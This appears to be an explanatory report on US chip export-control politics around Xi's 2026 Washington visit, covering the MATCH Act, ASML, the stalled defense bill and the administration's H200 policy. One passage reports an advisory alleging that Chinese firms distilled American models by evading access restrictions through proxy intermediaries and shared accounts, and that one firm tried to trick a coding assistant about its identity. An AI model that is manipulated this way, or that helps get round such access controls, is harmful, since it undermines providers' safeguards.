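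The list would cover machines that China cannot replace. A machine would qualify if Chinese manufacturers could not meet 75 per cent of current demand from China and the other countries of concern, or if chipmakers elsewhere would still prefer the market leader's product. The list would have to include all immersion DUV machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. Etching and deposition tools matter to Japan, whose largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. Japan has controlled 23 categories of chip equipment since 2023 and would have to add more.

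The other control would cover almost everything that particular customers buy. Those customers are Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips, Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, and every site belonging to five companies: Huawei, the contract manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Existing controls focus mainly on individual factories. Lawmakers worry that a company could buy a machine for an old factory and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

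Commerce and State would have 150 days to certify, for each allied country, either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that talks had failed. If talks had failed, Commerce would have to impose American controls on that country's equipment. The two departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If the bill became law in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, and a full extension would move it to late August.

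Representative Michael Baumgartner's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time but the administration less room to avoid acting:

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers American controls | Officials certify that talks with an ally have failed | Officials do not certify that every ally has aligned |
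| Repairs at listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with a less clear standard of review |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment |

What triggers the American controls could matter as much as the deadline. To certify failure under the Senate bill, officials would have to declare that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would "materially undermine" national security. If the administration certified neither success nor failure, it would miss a legal deadline, but the controls would not begin. Under the House text, Commerce would have to impose them if officials did nothing. The servicing rules also remained open to negotiation, and reports in December described a softer version.

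### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

BIS already claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make and sell abroad, on two main grounds. First, it can usually control a foreign product sent to China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. Second, the foreign direct product rule covers goods made with certain American software or technology, or in a plant that depends on them, even if the finished product has no American parts.

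The MATCH Act would extend American jurisdiction to any chipmaking machine that has any American content or contains even one computer chip whose maker presumably used American software or equipment to design or produce it. Nearly every modern chip fits that description, so the act would cover almost all chipmaking machines.

Commerce could also restrict the machines by controlling their parts. ASML's DUV machines need powerful lasers, which its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. BIS could let the lasers be exported to the Netherlands only on condition that they not go into machines for listed Chinese customers. The House text names DUV light sources as a possible choke point. American officials could not make Dutch customs stop a shipment, but they could penalise ASML and cut off its American supplies, so the company would have strong reasons to comply.

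Washington similarly restricted sales of the 1970i and 1980i on its own authority in 2023. The Netherlands aligned its rules with Washington's in September 2024 by introducing a licence requirement.

### A repair in Shanghai

Suppose SMIC has a 1980i in an advanced factory in Shanghai. Its laser needs a new part, and an engineer must then realign the machine.

| Who might help | September 2026 | Under the Senate bill, after the deadline |
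|---|---|---|
| ASML | Can supply the part and the engineer, with a Dutch licence where Dutch rules require one | Needs a licence for both and should expect a refusal |
| An American parts supplier | Needs a BIS licence, because SMIC is on a restricted list | Faces restrictions that BIS could not lift by itself |
| A dealer with a second-hand Dutch part | Depends on the part and where it is | May not sell it to SMIC, though BIS would have to find out about the sale |
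| SMIC's own technicians | Can do the work if they have the part and the skill | The same |

ASML would apply to the Dutch government for its licence if the Netherlands had aligned its rules, and to BIS otherwise. The rule would also cover remote help, because the bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and troubleshooting.

The machine would keep working for some time after the deadline, because SMIC could use spare parts from its stores, take parts from another machine, or accept lower yields. SMIC would also have at least five months' warning to buy more parts. The bill would require officials who wanted an extension to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

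### Objections from the Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch government shares some of Washington's security concerns but objects to American law governing Dutch exports. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a written reply to a member of parliament in May, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that each country is responsible for its own export rules and that European Union law requires the Netherlands to treat destinations alike and judge each application on its merits. A blanket policy of refusing exports to China would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The Senate bill also accepts other policies with "the same practical effect", so the Netherlands could formally keep case-by-case review while refusing nearly every application, but it would then be giving up the discretion it wants to defend.

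Dutch ministers lobbied against the bill for months. During Xi's visit, prime minister Rob Jetten was confident of reaching a compromise with Trump, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). But in November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that by early December Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress. American industry groups had also objected on diplomatic grounds in their letter of 3 September, Roll Call reported.

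ASML has a lot of money at stake in China, though less than its past sales suggest. China accounted for 33 per cent of its sales in 2025, and the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026. The bill did not cause this drop, since ASML had forecast a steep decline in October 2025, six months before the bill existed. If the 20 per cent estimate holds, ASML's October forecast of €44–45 billion in total sales implies about €9 billion from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

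ASML might recover part of this elsewhere. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reported in October that demand from the AI industry exceeded what the company could supply. ASML could sell a DUV machine meant for Shanghai to another buyer, if one wanted that model. The income from servicing machines already in China would be harder to replace.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. That same month, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, dismissed the competitive threat from those rivals, who he thought had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Both could be right, since a ban could motivate them. But China was already pushing hard for home-made equipment, and The Next Web reported that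 Beijing had told chipmakers to buy half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. The bill would also make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get foreign parts. Dassen may be right that a ban would increase their efforts, but Fouquet's assessment suggests that China would go without equivalent machines for some years.

### What Beijing threatened

China's commerce ministry warned in April that the bill would "severely disrupt the international economic and trade order". In July, after reports that all three bills would go into the Senate's defense bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

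China has the legal means to retaliate. A regulation from April allows action against companies that harm Chinese supply chains. Sjoerdsma (2026), *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)*, sent to the Dutch parliament in June, describes a separate decree that provides for a list of organisations that help carry out foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. If ASML refused a repair to comply with an American rule, China could punish it. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about Chinese countermeasures or about whether the EU would use its own laws to protect Dutch companies.

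### Do foreign competitors fill the gap?

The sponsors reply that American controls alone hurt American companies without stopping China, because foreign suppliers take over the business. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, complained to Congress about this "backfilling" in 2025 and threatened unilateral action.

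There is good evidence that differences between allied rules have helped China. Its chipmakers bought hundreds of DUV machines in 2023 and 2024, when Dutch controls were looser than American ones. Talks on servicing have also been slow. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was already pressing the Netherlands to stop repairs, but ASML could still do this work when Xi arrived in Washington. Both the purchases and the slow talks support the case for a deadline.

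The evidence that rivals have taken sales from American firms is weaker. No American company makes advanced lithography machines, so ASML's sales to China did not replace American ones. The argument fits etching and deposition tools better, because Applied Materials and Lam compete with Tokyo Electron in those markets. Applied projected in 2026 that it would lose up to $710 million in Chinese revenue that fiscal year, and Lam expected China's share of its revenue to fall from 43 per cent to below 30. Those figures do not show who gained the lost business. Some may have gone to Japan, and some to the Chinese suppliers that Beijing tells its chipmakers to use. Allied controls would not recover the sales that went to Chinese suppliers.

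## What did lawmakers demand during the visit, and why had they not voted?

When Xi landed near Washington on 23 September 2026, all three bills were still waiting for a vote in the full Senate. That day Schumer and three other Democratic senators held a news conference to demand that Trump refuse to bargain over AI chips and that Republicans allow a vote on the bills. The bills' lead Senate sponsors were all Republicans. The Senate had not voted because senators had tied the bills to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and Democrats had blocked debate on the NDAA in July for reasons unrelated to chips.

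### What the Democrats asked for

Schumer directed his remarks mainly at Trump. Roll Call reported that he said the president "must draw a hard line" and "could take action today" to keep advanced AI hardware and software out of China. Schumer was right about the law, because BIS can put a new rule into force immediately. Trump could have restored the presumption of denial for the H200 that day.

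Schumer had made much the same speech on the Senate floor the week before. *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that he wanted Trump to declare before meeting Xi that blocking China's access to chips and chipmaking machines was "non-negotiable". *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026), from the New York local news site FingerLakes1.com, adds that he called export restrictions the strongest tool for slowing China's AI development. He set no deadline for Congress to act on the bills.

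Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the people making the policy. She wanted Congress to set it through legislation, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to be "nowhere near the negotiating table" during the visit. The two had clashed before, after Huang declined to testify at the committee's 11 June public hearing on AI and then had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Warren pointed out that he had also found time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and for a trip to meet Xi.

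Barring Huang from the talks would probably have changed little, because he already had a personal relationship with Trump and could make his case at any time. Warren's right to demand information was a more practical tool. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced in July that she was using a legal power to make the administration hand over information on how it enforced the chip controls. She was probably relying on the clause in the Export Control Reform Act that opens licensing records to the responsible committees if the chair or the senior minority member asks. A minority senator has few other powers over export policy without Republican help.

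Andy Kim of New Jersey, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, also joined the news conference. His other main complaint was about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In early June he and Warren said that the administration's failure to update its rules might have let the most advanced American chips reach companies headquartered in China. They wanted the Commerce Department to close the gap "today" with clear guidance, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*. BIS did say around then that sales to such subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia need a licence.

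Chips were a much smaller part of the Democrats' broader case against the visit. On 24 September, 21 Democratic senators, including Schumer, issued a joint statement accusing Trump of "greenlighting sales of high-end chips and manufacturing equipment to China". They also demanded that he deliver a delayed $14 billion arms package to Taiwan and confront China over its help to Iran. *Democrats accuse Trump of "appeasing" China in state visit by Xi* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to both parties, quotes the statement at length.

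### Why they wanted a law and not a deal

Democrats had been making Warren's argument for a year. Before Trump met Xi in Busan in October 2025, Senate Democrats published a letter from Schumer, Kim and ten colleagues under a headline saying that AI chips should never be a bargaining chip. In the November letter about the Affiliates Rule, senators also asked Trump to ensure export controls were "no longer used as a bargaining chip", Nextgov reported. When Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, Kim, Schumer, Warren and others urged him to win lasting gains for American families without trading away security and jobs (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Kim, Schumer, Durbin, Reed, Shaheen, Warner, Coons, Schatz, Warren Statement*, 2026).

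The case for a law is that it would be harder to undo than a BIS rule. BIS can suspend its own rules overnight, so Trump can offer Xi a suspension and deliver it the next day. With a statute, he could only promise to ask Congress for a repeal, and Xi would have good reason to discount that promise. A law would therefore protect a control from being traded for soybean purchases or mineral shipments. It would also give companies and allied governments more confidence that the control would last, which matters if Washington wants the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of their own.

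Writing export controls into statute would leave American negotiators with less to offer. In the Busan truce, suspending the Affiliates Rule helped Washington get China to suspend its new rare earth controls. If that rule had been a statute, negotiators would have had to offer something else, perhaps deeper tariff cuts, or accept the Chinese controls. Whether that would have been a worse bargain depends on the rule's value, which Democrats and the administration disputed. A president who cannot lift controls may also bargain better, since the other side has no reason to press for a concession he cannot make.

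The three bills would only partly apply this principle. The Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips out of any deal while its ban lasted, but Trump could still offer Xi H200s, and BIS would still control the Affiliates Rule.

Democrats also wanted AI on the agenda. Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how to develop, test and use the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, scheduled a virtual hearing on the same idea for 23 September, with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among the witnesses. Khanna wanted "basic inspections and safety standards" that both countries could verify.

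These demands are compatible if safety rules benefit both sides and chip sales mainly benefit China. Pursuing both at once is harder, because Beijing can make its cooperation on safety conditional on getting chips. A legal ban would make it pointless for Beijing to demand chips during the talks, but it might also make China less willing to hold them.

### Where the Republicans stood

Banks, Cotton, Ricketts and Risch were sponsoring the bills in the Senate, and Mast's committee had approved versions of all three in the House. Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to put them in the manager's amendment. These senior Republicans were backing legislation that would take decisions away from a Republican president, mostly without attacking him.

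Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* reported in January, shortly after Trump allowed the H200 sales, that most Republicans were avoiding public criticism but that several members and aides in both chambers were privately unhappy. One person told Axios they had heard no support for the policy in the House. Mast's staff pitched his bill as a way for the White House to ensure that chip sales took account of national security. Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican who had not spoken out against the sales, similarly presented his bill to let BIS hire 25 technical experts as giving the administration the staff it needed.

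Axios relied on two unnamed sources, at least one of whom was passing on conversations with lawmakers, so its account is weak evidence of how many Republicans objected. The committee's 42–2 vote for the Overwatch Act that same month is better evidence, because it shows that at most a couple of its Republicans wanted to defend the president's freedom to license chips.

Some Republicans did press the administration directly. *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), a Reuters report in the Taipei Times, described how two senators, one from each party, had urged officials in June to tighten the rules so that contract manufacturers such as TSMC could not make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. This would have gone further than BIS's statement on the subsidiaries, which concerned sales of finished chips such as Nvidia's.

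The sharpest Republican criticism during the visit came from Wicker. On the night of 22 September he told the Senate that he would have advised against inviting Xi for "such a lavish welcome" if the White House had asked him. He called Xi a "brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator", according to the Associated Press story *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (ABC News, 2026). He suggested that Trump use the state dinner to raise China's harassment of Filipino sailors and the future of Taiwan, and he hoped for some progress on trade and AI. The story does not report that he mentioned the chip bills he had accepted.

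Other Republicans also focused on Xi's conduct or on Taiwan. Mitch McConnell and three colleagues wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press for arms sales to the island, and warned against withholding them for the sake of "keeping up diplomatic appearances". The House select committee on China, under its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, released a hostile video about Xi's rise to power. Steve Daines of Montana welcomed the summit. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reports that he called the relationship "too big to fail" and was glad to see the two presidents working constructively, but warned against taking China's progress in AI lightly.

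No Republican sponsor joined the Democrats' news conference. The election was six weeks away, and Schumer was accusing Trump of handing China the AI race. Appearing beside Schumer would have turned support for a bill into an attack on the president. It might also have endangered the bills, which still needed floor time from Republican leaders and Trump's signature.

### How the defense bill stalled

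The NDAA sets defense policy and authorizes military spending for the coming year. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members use it to carry measures that might not pass on their own. A separate bill on chip exports would need days of Senate floor time, which the majority leader controls, and Trump could veto it with little political risk. It is harder for him to veto the whole defense bill. He vetoed one in December 2020, his only NDAA veto, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

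Each chamber writes and passes its own version of the bill. Negotiators then merge the two, both chambers vote on the result without further changes, and the president signs or vetoes it. The table shows how far the fiscal year 2027 bill had progressed.

| Step | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services committee writes a bill | Done | Done |
| Full chamber debates, amends and passes it | Done by mid-October | Democrats blocked the start of debate on 14 July |
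| Negotiators agree on one text | Still to come | Still to come |
| Both chambers pass that text | Still to come | Still to come |

A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate, but opening debate takes 60 votes when enough senators object. Republicans held 53 seats and needed at least seven votes from the other side, which they didn't get on 14 July. Democrats opposed the war with Iran and thought the bill cost too much, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that Banks reposted the next day. The item also called the inclusion of the three bills in the manager's amendment a big win for China hawks.

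The blocked vote mattered because a manager's amendment is offered on the floor. Wicker's agreement made the bills likely to pass once debate began, but until then they were not part of the Senate's defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's text in mid-October, three weeks after Xi had gone home.

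In the House, Mast and Huizenga had submitted their bills as amendments in June. Submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may debate. When Roll Call described the tracking bill's progress in the House, it mentioned the Foreign Affairs Committee's vote in March but no provision in the defense bill. The Senate package, which had stalled, was therefore the surer route.

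Both parties contributed to the delay. Democrats were demanding votes on measures attached to a bill they had refused to debate ten weeks earlier. They can fairly answer that they had objected to a war and a budget, and that Republican leaders could have scheduled the chip bills separately. But those leaders had little reason to hold a separate vote, which would have forced Republicans to choose publicly between the bills and the president just before the midterm elections. By September Schumer was also accusing Trump of obstructing the language in the defense bill. In July the administration had not yet taken a public position on it.

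Waiting until after the 3 November elections was less unusual than the Democrats' urgency suggested. The five previous defense bills all became law in the second half of December. Negotiators can also work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text without a Senate vote on its own version, as they did in 2022 and 2024. The firm deadline was 3 January 2027, when the old Congress would end and every unfinished bill would lapse. A Senate vote during Xi's visit could not have changed the law before he left, because the House and Senate versions would still have needed merging, but both presidents would have learned what Congress was likely to do.

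### How the GAIN AI Act disappeared in 2025

In September 2025, Wicker included an earlier chip bill from Banks, the GAIN AI Act, in that year's manager's amendment. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them abroad.

The White House and Nvidia both opposed the GAIN AI Act. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note, reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was urging Senate Republicans to take it out. The administration feared the act would interfere with its plan to sell American technology widely around the world and with its recent chip deals involving China. Sacks warned separately that China was quickly reducing its dependence on American chips, and that the United States could lose the AI race to Huawei if American firms could not sell more widely.

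The Senate kept the GAIN AI Act anyway and passed the defense bill on 9 October 2025 by 77 votes to 20. The House version had no such provision. Negotiators from the two chambers left the act out of the compromise they published on 7 December. The next day Trump announced the H200 sales.

Members never voted on removing the GAIN AI Act. Negotiators settle the final text in private, and a provision that only one chamber has passed is easy to give up when the White House objects. Members could then only accept or reject the whole defense bill, and few would vote against military pay over a rule about chip orders. Wicker's acceptance therefore guaranteed little in 2026. The GAIN AI Act was dropped even though the full Senate had passed a bill containing it, and the three new bills were still in an amendment that nobody had been able to offer.

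The three measures did have some advantages. House committee members had approved versions of all of them, so they would reach the negotiators with some backing in the House as well as the Senate. Lawmakers had also since seen the administration approve the H200 sales that the GAIN AI Act would have slowed.

The act was defeated, but its main idea, putting American customers first, is also in BIS's January conditions for H200 licences and in the Overwatch Act. BIS can drop its condition at any time.

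## How did the Trump administration defend its policy?

White House spokesman Kush Desai responded to Schumer's news conference the same day, writing that the administration had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", Roll Call reported. He added that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while Joe Biden's administration let critical technologies go abroad. The defence was odd because the Trump administration had spent the previous nine months arguing that China should be able to buy more American chips.

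### The case for selling older chips

David Sacks, who advised Trump until March 2026, supplied the theory behind the policy. As Khawam summarises it, Washington does better by letting Chinese AI run on American chips than by pushing China to build its own. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei or its smaller rival Cambricon. The money helps those companies design better chips, and the developer's engineers learn to work with Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's. If the developer can buy Nvidia's H200s, Huawei loses the order. Washington also gains leverage, because the developer would face a costly switch if Washington ever cut off the supply.

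The sales also bring in money that chipmakers can spend on research, and the US Treasury takes its 25 per cent. But H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so they weren't yet paying for much research.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a more cautious case to the House Science Committee on 14 January. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* describes this as the administration's first public testimony on the new rules. Kratsios called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said that China still wouldn't be able to buy Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. "We're not opening the floodgates," he said, pointing to the rule that caps sales to China at half of American sales. He added that Chinese companies couldn't put H200s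 in data centres abroad to compete with American cloud companies such as Amazon.

Bill Foster, a Democrat, warned that China might use the chips for nuclear weapons design and military logistics. Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do such work. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, believes China's main problem is the quantity of chips. If he is right, Kratsios's answer is weak, because a laboratory that already has adequate chips can still use many more. Pottinger told another House committee the same day that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation.

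Sacks's argument is in some tension with Kratsios's. To keep Chinese developers dependent and take business from Huawei, American companies have to sell a lot of chips that are better than Huawei's, while Kratsios assured Congress that the chips were second-rate and their numbers limited. Both can be right if the H200 is worse than Blackwell but better than anything Huawei makes, and if the cap is as generous as Khawam estimates. But sales on that scale would also add a great deal to China's computing power, which is the critics' objection.

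Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, emphasised the conditions, telling Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licensing terms. He seems to have accepted the dependence argument too. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had largely persuaded him and Trump that selling weaker chips would keep China from developing its own.

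### Who was still in office when Xi arrived

Sacks had given up his White House post six months before the visit. He said on 26 March that his time as a special government employee, a temporary status, had ended, according to Reuters. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, where he could make recommendations but had no authority over licences. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, was due to leave at the end of June, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

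The weekend before Xi landed, Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw this as an attempt to repair the industry's public image. Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, had apparently taken over much of the coordination. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that she managed the departments' work on AI for eight months.

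Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, were still at Commerce, where they ran the licensing system. With Sacks gone, they had the most direct control over chip policy.

### Was Trump the first president to bargain over controls?

Schumer's claim that Trump was "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls" to the Chinese is literally wrong. In October 1994 Bill Clinton's administration agreed to lift sanctions that had blocked some satellite exports to China, in return for a Chinese promise not to export certain missiles. But those sanctions were a penalty for missile sales, whereas Trump suspended the Affiliates Rule in Busan as part of a trade truce.

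Khawam writes that China made access to chips a priority in its dealings with the Biden administration and lobbied hard for more powerful hardware. The United States had long held that national security controls were not negotiable. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in January that Trump had used them "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China".

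Trump had done something similar in his first term, when he lifted a ban on American sales to ZTE in 2018 after linking the case to trade talks and to his relationship with Xi. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, had violated sanctions on Iran. Schumer's criticism would have been easier to defend if he had said that Trump was unusually willing to relax export controls in exchange for commercial concessions.

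### Was this the strictest regime in modern history?

Desai's claim is harder to defend. From 1950 to 1971 the United States banned almost all trade with China, which was stricter than any system of chip licences. If "modern history" means the years since October 2022, when Biden introduced the first broad controls on AI chips, the fair comparison is with Biden's record.

| Control | Under Biden | Under Trump, up to Xi's visit | Stricter |
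|---|---|---|---|
| Performance thresholds for AI chips | Introduced in 2022, tightened in October 2023 | Unchanged | Equal |
| Blackwell sales to China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Equal |
| H200 sales to China | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review, with about 879,000 H200s and other AI chips approved by the end of May 2026 | Biden |
| H20 sales to China | No licence needed | Licence needed from April 2025; sales permitted again from July | Trump, on paper |
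| Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Restrictions covered only the company named | The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks, then Trump suspended it | Equal during the truce |
| Chip sales to the rest of the world | BIS issued the "AI diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025 | BIS said in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule | Biden, on paper |
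| New companies on the Entity List, BIS's main blacklist | 140 on one day in December 2024 | None between autumn 2025 and the visit | Biden |

The last row is based on a review of the Federal Register by Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. They found in November that Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year.

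Desai has a point about Biden's early rules. The 2022 thresholds restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made a version of its best chip with slower connections, the H800, and sold it in China without a licence until BIS closed that gap in October 2023. The H800 had about the same TPP as the H200, though less memory. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model. For much of 2023, then, Biden's rules on chips of this class were looser than Trump's January 2026 rule, which imposed a cap and required laboratory tests and declarations about users.

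But the Biden administration tightened its rules when it saw how companies were getting around them. By the time Trump took office, China could not expect to get a licence for a chip like the H200. Trump's chip controls were looser than the ones he inherited. He kept most of Biden's system and added a licence requirement for the H20 and a rule on subsidiaries that he soon suspended, but he relaxed the rules for the most powerful chips that China had any prospect of buying.

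### Chips that reached China through other countries

The administration could point to some tightening. Roll Call reported that the administration had tried to stop Nvidia's B200s from reaching China through third countries. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell Blackwell-class chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought such chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. Neither account helps Desai much, because BIS was either slow to close a gap or failing to enforce an existing rule against any exporters who ignored it.

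Renting chips was a separate problem because it was legal. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, BIS was working out in August how Chinese AI firms rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from China's Moonshot AI, drew attention to the practice. By the end of the month officials were reportedly preparing a rule on remote access, which companies might see as early as September. In *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, Tom's Hardware called it a cut-down version of Biden's diffusion rule.

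BIS issued the rule on 16 November, almost eight weeks after Xi arrived. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of an "unacceptable risk of diversion". On paper, entry 3A090 already required a licence for the strongest chips everywhere, but that text was apparently left over from the diffusion rule. The new requirement lets BIS ask who a data centre's customers will be before the chips arrive, and refuse a sale if a customer is a Chinese AI developer, though it doesn't make renting a chip an export.

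The best test of enforcement was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips. *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*, by Catalini and Rugaber, reports that BIS began investigating the company in 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had illegally shipped chips to China. The government could put Megaspeed on the Entity List without a conviction, because listing is an administrative decision by several departments, with Commerce in charge. Curi and Caputo report that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce to act since autumn 2025, but Megaspeed was still not on the list when Xi arrived.

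### The accusation against six Chinese AI companies

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an "industrial scale". The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness".

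Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and uses the answers as training examples. Companies often do this with their own models, and the advisory accepts that the technique is legitimate. It objects to how these six companies got access. American AI companies restrict who may use their models and for what. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies got around the restrictions by using a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from, and by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. If one route was blocked, their software switched automatically to another.

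The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding assistant into believing it was a MiniMax product. The advisory also says that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but both American models came out after that period, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 by January 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models later, which may explain part of the confusion. The mistake is a reason for caution about the details, though it doesn't show that the accusation is false.

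China's foreign ministry rejected the charge the next day. Spokesperson Mao Ning said China's AI development resulted from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao, speaking two weeks before Xi's visit, also called for more cooperation on AI. The reported remarks do not address the transfer stations or the shared subscriptions.

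The advisory imposed no penalties. It asked American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. By 11 November, Commerce had not added any of the six to the Entity List in response, though Z.AI had been on it since the last days of Biden's term.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the copying as a sign of American strength. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said on the day of the advisory. But the agencies say distillation makes training a leading model much quicker and cheaper. If so, a Chinese company can do more with each H200 it buys, which is an argument against selling the chips.

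### The split inside the administration

Some of Trump's cabinet wanted tougher enforcement. Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, report that in May, in August and on 5 November Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted. At the November meeting, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and trade representative Jamieson Greer all favoured action. Lutnick warned that it "will start a trade war with China". Trump told them to "get it done", and Lutnick offered to come back with options.

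Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room before they saw Trump, and details from unnamed officials in a feud deserve some scepticism. But Bessent confirmed the main point publicly, saying on television in mid-November that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". By then Huang had resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China. China denied the spying allegations.

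The remote-access rule also showed signs of this dispute. Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026) noted in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* that Commerce published the rule but said it was acting at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, thought this wording suggested that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Hours after the order, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and that acting could cause "a blow-up with China".

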